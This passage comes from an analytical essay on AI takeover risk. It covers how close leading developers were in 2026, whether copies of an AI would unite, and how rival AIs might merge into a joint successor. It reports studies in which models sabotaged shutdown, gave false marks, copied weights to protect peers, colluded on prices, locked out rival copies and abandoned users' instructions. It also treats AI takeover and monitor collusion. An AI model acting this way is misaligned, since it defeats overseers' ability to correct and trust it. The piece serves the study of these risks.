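With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. But if its leaders trust themselves to control a superintelligence and value winning alone at 12, they do better by racing no matter what the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The argument for holding back should therefore persuade only leaders who take the dangers seriously. Aschenbrenner and others who favour an American victory think the United States could manage these dangers better than China.

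In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It races because it regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad as one that nobody controls. An agreement with inspections could change that decision by lowering the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, even if it could not rule out cheating.

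Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary commercial AI. By late 2026 this looked doubtful, because the companies with the most advanced unreleased models were also selling AI to the public. Inspectors would have to look at what a company was training, since they could learn little from the fact that it had a large data centre.

Neither deterrence nor an agreement of this kind would work well if a few chips were enough to build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman assume that only states with a lot of computing power could build one. If Byrnes's low estimate is right, tens of thousands of groups could build one in ordinary offices, with no special power supply for a satellite to find. A government can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors might still help if AI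 needed much less computing power, but the inspectors would first have to know where to look.

Governments could try to control the method instead. Byrnes points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and a court found the restrictions unconstitutional. Large companies could run a published method on many more chips than a small group could, but this advantage would help only if they learned of the method before the small group's AI became too powerful to stop.

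### How close the leaders were in 2026

Most plans for avoiding a DSA are more likely to work if the leading developers are close together. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that certain formulas cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, which gives a useful measure of the gap between the two developers (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

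The two releases were about four hours apart, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The proofs shared some ideas but differed at several important steps. Anthropic's proof also showed that the number of operations has to grow somewhat faster than OpenAI's proof did. It therefore seems unlikely that one company copied the other's proof.

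If two companies had been working on the problem and one's AI had been a year ahead in mathematics, that AI would probably have found a proof many months before its rival. Two proofs on the same day suggest that the gap was much smaller. They are also better evidence than a comparison of public products, because at least Anthropic used an internal model, and a DSA would come from a company's best AI, whether or not it was for sale.

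But four hours is the gap between the announcements, and the discoveries may have been further apart. Either company could have had its proof for weeks and published when it heard about the other's. Luck also plays a part in solving any single problem. Still, other results from that month also suggest that neither company was far ahead in general, because each got to some of them first. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, while OpenAI settled how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size, a problem that Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* as a central mystery since the late 1960s.

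Other developers were not very far behind either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate is more than a year old. It also leaves out models that companies have not released, so the full gap was probably larger.

Followers stay close partly by training their own models on the answers of better ones. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect such copying. Followers can only copy models they can use, so if the leaders kept their best models to themselves during a takeoff, followers would lose one of their main ways to catch up.

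A gap of a few months is also reassuring only if progress is slow enough. If ability rose a millionfold over two years, as in the earlier example, a three-month lead would mean more than five times the ability. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that nobody had a decisive lead then, but weaker evidence that nobody could gain one later.

### Old flaws in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. This again suggests that the two companies were close together, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot measure the gap.

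The discovery is a clear example of free energy. The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics, but as far as the public knows, nobody had found them or gained an advantage from them. Once AI became good enough at mathematics to find them, whoever had that AI could use them to read or forge messages that everyone else thought were safe.

The companies' response resembled Christiano's plan. They told the American government, kept their methods secret, and urged everyone to switch to newer standards without the weaknesses. A few months earlier, they and others had signed an open letter that called for using AI to repair old weaknesses during a "defenders' window" before attackers could exploit them (reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

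Finding a weakness first is easier than removing it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The attack affected no working system, so nobody had to replace anything. But the cryptography in the December announcement is already in use. Even though Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong, they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027, though they will move their most critical systems earlier. A developer three months behind them could find the same weaknesses before they finish, and many other organisations will take longer.

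Nobody has shown that these weaknesses would have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, however, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". An intruder that can read secret messages still needs weapons, factories or human helpers to rule the world, though stolen secrets and money could help it get them.

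The outcome also depended on who found the weaknesses. Two companies did, so neither could count on being the only one to know, and both chose to warn the government. If a single AI had found the weaknesses and hidden them from its makers, nobody would have known they needed to switch.

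## A million copies with one goal

A company that trains a very capable model will run many copies of it, but plans for spreading power among many AIs treat each AI as one party. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at one company. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong reasons to copy an AI and let the copies share what they learn, because developers will get more work out of it that way. The essay compares this to how humans overtook chimpanzees by learning from one another.

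A million copies of an AI could act together as one very large power, or each could pursue its own interests and have the others as rivals, like the hundred conspirators Bostrom imagined turning on each other. The outcome depends largely on whether the AI's goal refers to the AI itself.

### Goals that refer to their owner

An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. A goal is indexical if it contains such a word. Two copies of an AI with the goal "I have resources" would want different things, because each would want the resources for itself. Two copies with the non-indexical goal "The world contains many paperclips" want the same world, and neither minds which of them makes the paperclips.

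Many human goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the person who holds them. Two copies of the same woman would probably vote for the same party, but they would have only one house, one job and one husband between them.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows how much the difference matters. Two copies, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how many tonnes of steel A and B receive.

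| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 and 3 (total 6) | 0 and 5 (total 5) |
| A defects | 5 and 0 (total 5) | 1 and 1 (total 2) |

If each copy wants steel for itself, it does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 tonnes instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 tonne each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

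Now suppose that both copies want the world to contain paperclips, and that a tonne of steel makes the same number of paperclips whoever owns it. Each copy then cares only about the total. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other copy cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other defects, so both copies cooperate. They need no promises, trust or punishments, whereas AIs with different goals would need an agreement they could rely on.

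The copies do not have to be perfectly unselfish. With these numbers, a copy still does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, as long as it values the other's steel more than two thirds as much as its own.

But copies with a shared goal do not always know what to do. Suppose a copy that defects against a cooperator gets 7 tonnes instead of 5. The total is now highest, at 7, when one copy cooperates and the other defects. Both copies want that outcome, but if they think alike and cannot talk, neither can tell which of them should defect.

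Selfish copies might also find a way to cooperate. Two exact copies in identical situations will make the same choice, so each might reason that it is in effect choosing for both, and that 3 tonnes are better than 1. This reasoning weakens once the copies have different experiences, and present models do not reliably follow it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the AI agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. A commenter on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* pointed out that indexical preferences could cause conflict even between identical systems.

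### Passing the goal on

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to give that goal to any better AI it builds to replace itself, because a successor with the same goal will make more paperclips than one whose goal is to make staples. Shutting down the old AI doesn't set back its goal, as long as the new one continues the work. The same reasoning applies when an AI rewrites its own code.

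An AI whose goal is "I have resources" gains nothing when a successor has them instead. If it gives the successor a goal in the same words, the successor will want resources for itself and become a rival. The AI could instead replace "I" with its own name, so that the successor wants the original AI to have resources. But that goal is non-indexical, meaning that it refers to the same AI no matter who holds it, and a million servants who shared it would also act as a single power.

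Rules about an AI's own conduct are harder to pass on. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* argued that an AI that refuses to commit murder itself might still build a successor without that refusal, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will make sure its successor wants this too. The commenter said that rules about one's own conduct need "extra machinery" to reach successors, and compared them to disgust at picking up insects. Someone with this disgust may be happy to let another person or a machine pick the insects up, and might even be glad to lose the feeling if it got in the way.

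Many of the restraints people want to put on an AI, such as never lying to its operators, are rules of this kind. An AI could obey all of them and still build a successor with the same goals for the world but without the rules that had kept the first AI safe.

Byrnes replied that a goal can be non-indexical without being only about the distant future. An AI that wants a certain man to end up with power might lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible, and hand it to him years later. If it instead wants him to hold power continuously, it can't do this, and it has to let him correct it along the way. Every copy and successor can share the second goal, because it doesn't mention any particular AI. Byrnes meant this only as an illustration, not as a plan for making AI safe.

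"I want to be a good friend" is indexical, but Byrnes thought it might also apply to successors, because people feel responsible for the results of what they start. A man who builds a robot to murder his friend has been a bad friend, even though he didn't do the killing himself. Byrnes was unsure whether this idea of responsibility had loopholes, or whether it would survive closer philosophical examination. He also wondered whether he was implicitly translating the goal into "I want you to continuously thrive", which is non-indexical. The commenter agreed that such a goal could be fairly stable, but thought the versions with the fewest loopholes looked more like goals about consequences.

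This suggests that developers could make good conduct last longer by turning it into a goal about the world. For example, "I do not deceive the operators" might become "nobody deceives the operators". But an AI with that goal has a reason to control everyone who might deceive the operators. Making a restraint pass more securely to copies and successors may therefore also give them more reason to seek power.

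### Larger organisations

If copies do stay united, they could form much larger organisations than people can. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) starts from the fact that large companies have many advantages over small ones. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the argument, explains that companies do not grow without limit because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than their number.

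A simple model shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose each worker in a company produces one unit a day, and each pair of workers loses a thousandth of a unit a day to meetings, misunderstandings and disputes. A thousand workers form about 500,000 pairs, so they produce 1,000 units and lose about 500. Beyond that size, each new worker lowers net output. If each pair lost only a hundredth as much, the best size would be 100,000 workers, and they would produce about 50,000 units after losses.

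Copies with the same non-indexical goal would avoid many of these problems. They would not need bonuses to work hard, would not hide their mistakes to win promotion, and would not leave to start a competing firm. They would still have to tell each other what they knew and divide up the work.

The same could happen to a whole country if its AIs all served one leader or a small, united group. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that such a country could out-compete any other that was unwilling to do the same and had no compensating advantage. Dai thought many accounts of a slow takeoff overlooked this. A smooth takeoff could also end with one winner this way, because a leading country or company could keep growing past the size at which human organisations become unwieldy.

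Very large organisations of copies would also have a weakness, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic set 30 agents to work at once on building a computer game, 18 of them independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs, and each flooded it with requests to get its own job through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A million copies might all try the same bad idea on the same day, whereas in an economy of separate firms it may ruin only the firms that try it.

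### Different knowledge, separate lives and private rewards

Copies with the same goal can still disagree about how to reach it, because they know different things. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while those that favoured the right one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17 to 36 percent. Committees of people fail in a similar way, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

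Copies may also develop different motives. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI's motives could shift as it learns on the job, and copies doing different jobs would change in different ways. At Agent-4's thinking speed, 50 times that of a human, two copies that did not communicate for a week would each have nearly a year of separate experience.

Copies that want paperclips would have a reason to keep each other's goals from changing, since a copy that lost interest in paperclips would make fewer of them. They could regularly combine what they had learned, or shut down any copy whose goal had changed. A copy that still wanted paperclips might accept being shut down to prevent such changes, but one that had come to want something else would have a reason to hide it. Small changes may do little harm, because copies can cooperate without caring equally about everything.

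Training might also give an AI an indexical goal from the start. An AI that learns from reward might come to want a high score for itself. A million copies of it would then have different goals, because each would want its own score to be high, but they might still help each other seize the computers that give out the rewards. They might not fight over the result, because setting a million scores to the maximum takes hardly more work than setting one.

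Developers can reward copies as a group instead of individually. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate instructions, and predicts that this will change as companies train agents to cooperate. Giving every member of a team the same score favours agents that care about the team's success. The combined power of such agents would then depend partly on whether the developer trained them in teams of ten or of a million.

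### Copies that work for different people

An AI assistant whose goal is to get its own user what she asked for has an indexical goal, so copies of it that work for different people have different goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when such copies have to share something scarce. They ran five models through 77 scenarios of four kinds. In one kind, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, and in another, patients competed for urgent appointments at a full clinic. In some runs a single agent served everyone, while in others each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

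The table shows the results for two Claude models. For the computing budget and the queue of software changes waiting for release, the figures are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost their slot got a new one.

| | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
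|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth kind of scenario, assistants arranged a group order or booking, and a single agent met one user's particular request about twice as often as a team did.

Conflicting loyalties were only part of the problem. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything about the computing jobs fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the booking, but that agent often acted before the message arrived. But the GPT and Qwen agents also harmed others directly, often cancelling or cutting back other users' computing jobs without permission, while Opus 5 never did.

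Simple changes removed much of the loss. With better instructions, teams of Opus 5 agents at the clinic succeeded 95 percent of the time, more often than the single agent. Claude teams of four or eight that shared a computing budget also did better than a single agent once a leader told them to prioritize the most valuable jobs. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to appoint such a leader when agents from different owners meet.

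Anthropic set up a sharper conflict by telling three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock each other out of their accounts and write programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of the runs, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

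Having the same weights did not make these copies loyal to one another. But Mythos 5 was able to settle such a conflict, which is a reason not to rely on rivalry between copies. The truces also show how copies with different orders can end up following a plan of their own instead of their users' instructions.

### Copies that work for the same goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The agent and the team each had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of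 the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and sending the rest home at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Most teams chose to save more money than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. Using a more capable model did not reliably make teams better or worse.

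The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers in a team worked on their own parts and were less likely to test the whole program, or to fix it when they saw that patients would die. On average, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. That gap fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

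Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what safety required and to let one programmer change any part of the program. That usually made the team roughly as safe as the single agent.

This resembles the problem with rules of conduct, because each programmer could do its own job properly without making sure that the finished program was safe. Developers who test one copy of an AI may therefore learn too little about how a thousand will behave together, which is a danger even if nobody has built an AI with a bad goal.

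Identical copies can also get in each other's way by choosing the same thing. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents a job each and a choice of two servers, one that could finish six jobs and one that could finish two. The agents received the same prompt and could not see each other's choices. In four of the five models tested, nearly all of them chose the larger server, so they finished about six jobs instead of the possible eight. When each agent also received a different, unexplained number, the average number of jobs finished rose to 7.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine received the same number, the averages were 5.1 and 5.5.

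Each agent in this experiment had the goal of finishing its own job, so the experiment did not test a shared goal. But copies whose only goal was to maximize the total would lose just as much by crowding onto one server. They could easily prevent this with serial numbers and a rule that the copies with the last two numbers go to the smaller server.

Copies can already divide up some kinds of work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and let them talk on a forum. The agents specialised and built their own tools, and with Mythos Preview as the model they found 266 flaws. Agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. In code that both methods searched, they needed similar computation per flaw. The group's main advantage was that it could look wherever flaws were easiest to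 find.

### From present models to a superintelligence

These experiments are weak evidence that a superintelligence's copies would fail to unite. They involved at most a few dozen agents and usually lasted only hours. Most of the agents had separate memories and little or no training in working together, whereas Byrnes's "telepathic" copies would directly share what they learned. Many of the failures also had simple remedies that a superintelligence could think of for itself, such as a leader, a serial number or a rule to read new messages before acting. A superintelligence could also take over without perfect cooperation, as the Spanish conquerors did while quarrelling among themselves.

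The experiments count more strongly against the idea that copies cooperate automatically because they are copies. The kind of goals developers give their AIs therefore matters, especially if they want some copies to monitor others. A copy monitoring others has no reason to report one that is stealing chips to make paperclips if it wants paperclips too, but if it wants only its own reward, it might report the theft if the developers rewarded it enough.

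But selfish copies may collude too. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't talk directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny. The copies had different interests, but they all gained by cooperating against the customers.

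AIs may also protect each other without making a deal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that eight leading models sometimes acted, without being asked, to save another AI from being shut down. They gave it false marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights to another server. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, found the same general pattern and added a comparison with a human employee who would be fired for a low mark. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty to other AIs does not seem to explain their behavior. Models that cover up for colleagues of any kind are still unreliable monitors.

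Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted that there was no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the others.

Developers could use a different company's model as the guard, since it would be less likely to share the first model's goal or make the same mistakes. That would help only as long as the two models did not make a deal with each other.

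## Rival AIs that merge or build a joint successor

Unlike two copies of an AI that share a non-indexical goal, two AIs with different goals may want different outcomes. To cooperate for long, each needs a way to make the other keep its agreements. Dai (2008), in a short mailing list message titled *trade or merge?*, suggested that they could solve this problem permanently by merging into a single AI.

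Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, began by considering two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds others, which economists call agency costs. For as long as the merged company exists, its owners have to monitor managers and employees who have interests of their own.

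Two AIs could build a third whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then give it all their information and property. Each would check once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goal. Wei Dai thought this much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show its rival one program and run another, but both AIs could watch every step of building a new one.

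Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. He was less sure about minds that could rewrite themselves but could not merge. A group of them might agree to adopt the same combined goal, and a trusted third party could check that each had done so. But once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to check an agreement between them, so the process might stop just short of a singleton.

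If Dai is right, the world could end up with one ruler even if no AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. A lead of a few months would then mostly affect each AI's share in the merger.

### Dividing the gains from peace

Suppose two AIs, A and B, share a world with 100 units of resources. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. A has a 70 percent chance of winning, so A can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from fighting, and B can expect 0.3 × 80 = 24.

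| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Peace, on the worst terms A would accept | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Peace, on the worst terms B would accept | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Peace, with an equal share of the saving | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Any peaceful split that gives A between 56 and 76 units is better for both than war. If they equally divide the 20 units they save by avoiding war, A gets 66 and B gets 34. They could build a successor that spends 66 units on A's goal and 34 on B's.

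These figures assume that each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, as it would be to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If the value of resources to each AI rose only with their square root, both would be more averse to risk, which would leave more room for a deal. A would accept as little as 39 units and B as little as 7. But if each AI needed at least 60 units to achieve anything, no division would satisfy both. B would rather take its 30 percent chance in a war than accept 34 units, which would be useless to it.

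The AIs must also roughly agree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 80 percent and B puts its chance at 50 percent. A then demands at least 64 of the 100 units and B at least 40, so no split satisfies both. Because war would destroy a fifth of everything, they can disagree somewhat and still make a deal, as long as their estimates add up to no more than 125 percent.

Splitting the saving equally can also reward threats. If B builds a weapon that would make the war destroy 50 units instead of 20, fighting is worth only 35 to A and 15 to B. An equal split of the saving then gives A 60 units and B 40, so B gains six units from the weapon without using it. In an online discussion of such mergers, one participant argued that the AIs would not need to build the weapons, because they could predict the outcome of an arms race and write it into the deal. Another expected each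 AI to exaggerate its strength, as North Korea had done by parading wooden missiles.

Secret advantages are harder to bargain over. If A has found a flaw in B's defences, it deserves a larger share by the logic of the example, but showing B the flaw would let B repair it. In exchange for the information, B could promise to design the successor to give A more if the flaw turned out to be real. A might still refuse, because just hearing that a flaw existed could help B find it. Fearon's two causes of war, hidden strength and promises nobody can rely on, would therefore remain a problem until the merger was nearly complete.

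### Harsanyi's theorem

Dai's proposal to average the two goals has a mathematical basis. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If both parties have the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to, a machine that follows a Pareto-optimal plan is maximizing the expected value of

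w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

One can see why by plotting each plan as a point, with its expected value to one party on one axis and to the other party on the other. Because the parties can choose between plans by lottery, the points fill a region without dents. Through any point on the region's outer edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

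The weights do not always settle how much each party gets. In the war example, a successor that gives A's goal even slightly more weight will spend all 100 units on it, because it values each unit spent there more. If the weights are equal, it has no preference between a 66/34 split and any other. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this as an open problem and suggests changing the parties' utility functions very slightly, so that only one division is best.

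Dai found a related difficulty within two months of his original message. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that succeeds if it turns at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips, and another that succeeds if it turns at least 60 percent into staples. Neither AI values a smaller share. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or divided the universe equally.

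Suppose one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants to make staples. A joint successor that gave both goals equal weight would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed. If it had a 90 percent chance of success with paperclips and an 88 percent chance with staples, it would make only paperclips. The staple maker would foresee this and refuse to merge. It would accept a roughly even chance of getting its way, but a machine that maximizes a weighted sum never has a reason to prefer a coin toss to the better option. The AIs could toss the coin themselves and give the successor only the winner's goal, but that would work only if the loser could not back out.

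### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires shared beliefs. In another example from the September 2008 message, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the dollar would be worth 2 if spent on something else. Each AI is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each values an attempt at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so each makes one. A successor with the average of their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance and value an attempt at only 1.35, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and decline to merge.

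This was a problem for Dai's own proposal, because in July he had suggested averaging the AIs' beliefs as well as their goals. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI and Berkeley, worked out what the parties should do instead. He was considering nations or companies that might build one powerful machine together if they could agree on what it should do, and would otherwise race to build their own.

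Critch and Russell explain the result with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

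A robot with fixed weights cannot follow that plan. If Alice's weight is below a third, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour, and if her weight is above two thirds, it gives the whole cake to her. Anywhere in between, it cuts the cake in half. To be Pareto-optimal, the robot has to judge what is good for Alice by Alice's beliefs and what is good for Bob by Bob's. It also has to change their weights as it learns more:

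current weight = starting weight × probability the party gave to what the robot has seen

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her wishes now count nine times as much as his, so the robot gives her the cake, in effect settling a bet between them.

Over a long period, such bets could take nearly everything from one side. If Alice gave a 60 percent chance to each of ten events that all happened, and Bob gave each 40 percent, her weight would end up about 58 times his. An AI with slightly worse predictions could agree to a merger on equal terms and soon have hardly any influence on the successor. Both AIs would accept the bets beforehand because each would expect to win.

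They cannot both be right. Sharing the cake equally always produces a total value of 40, while the plan they prefer always produces 30. AIs would therefore have good reason to compare evidence before betting on it, which might resolve many disagreements. Critch assumes the parties have already done this and still disagree. He leaves open how they should trade information (Alice might give up some of her weight to learn what Bob knows) and how to stop them from lying about their beliefs or about how well they would do without a deal.

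In 2019, a commenter raised Critch's result, and Dai replied that AIs able to merge would probably use a decision-making method that still worked after a merger. He suspected that one already existed, but said he had not spent much time on the question.

### Making the deal hold

A fair bargain is of little use if the stronger party can break it. Dai illustrated this with two countries, one of which would win a war with 90 percent probability. To avoid a war, they agree to roll a ten-sided die, and the weaker country keeps its independence only if one particular number comes up. If it does, the stronger country can attack anyway and still have a 90 percent chance of winning. By agreeing to the roll, the weaker country has then cut its chance of survival from 10 percent to 1 percent. Compensation has the same weakness, because the stronger party can later take back whatever it paid.

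AIs might be able to make firmer promises than countries can, because they could show each other their code. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over steel, two selfish AIs both defected and got 1 tonne each instead of 3. Suppose each AI instead hands in a program that reads the other's program before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both AIs hand in this program, each gets 3 tonnes. An AI that switches to a different program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

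The letter-for-letter rule is fragile, because one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two such programs can both finish their proofs, even though it might seem that each would have to wait for the other. Critch showed in 2016 that this also works for programs with limited time to look for a proof.

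Proving something about a neural network with trillions of learned numbers is much harder than proving it about a short program. Each AI would also have to be sure that its rival would run the code it had read. One sceptic in the online discussion argued that an AI clever enough to prove it would cooperate could also fake the proof. Building a successor together avoids part of this problem, since both AIs know from the start what is in it. They then have to transfer their resources to it without giving either a chance to cheat partway through.

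*AI 2027* expects this step to be tricky even for superintelligences, and describes a gradual handover in which both sides replace their old AIs with the successor a little at a time. Suppose each side has 100 data centres and has replaced 30 percent of its AIs. If one side then broke the deal, it would have 70 data centres against its rival's 100 and the 30 of its own that already run the successor. Keeping secret data centres is also risky, because the successor is required to look for them.

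This protection is weaker when the sides are unequal. If A starts with 70 data centres and B with 30, A still has the larger force until it has replaced about 29 percent of its AIs. B would therefore want A to go first, or to start with its most important sites.

The AIs also have to know how to give the successor the right goal. According to *AI 2027*, designing such a successor is impossible today but will be easy once somebody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it pursue the goals its designers intend. People have not solved that problem, and an AI that merged without solving it would be risking its whole future. In the war example, fighting would lose the two AIs 20 units. If the successor had more than a 20 percent chance of going wrong and serving neither side, the two AIs together could expect more from fighting. AIs might therefore trade and threaten each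 other for some time before they could merge.

### Objections to merging, and Dai's replies

When Dai returned to the subject in 2019, one commenter objected that advanced AIs may not have explicit utility functions. An AI's values may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can write down, so there would be nothing to average. Dai answered that merging utility functions was only an example. Two AIs might instead find the parts of their networks that represent their values and build a successor that uses both to score each outcome. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of it to separate, he expected AIs with a tidier design to outcompete it because they could merge.

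Elsewhere he argued that AIs don't need utility functions to merge. They could negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise, somewhat as two parents do when they raise a child, but more reliably and with far less effort. He also expected self-improving AIs to develop a clear statement of their values, because this would protect them from manipulation and accidental change. An AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would find it easier to merge and to state its values than an AI with goals as complicated as a human's. Dai worried that the AIs best able to join forces might be the ones that cared least about people.

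The same commenter thought AIs might find cooperation harder than people do. A program that has broken an agreement can copy itself to a computer on another continent, while a person has only one body to hide from the police. AIs may also differ from one another much more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

Dai replied that developers can try a far wider range of minds than biological evolution could, and that some of those minds must be much better than humans at working together. He argued that developers or natural selection will eventually favour this ability because it is so useful in competition. Another commenter objected that evolution also favours those who benefit from cooperation without contributing. Dai said he meant cooperation with some way to ensure that both sides took part.

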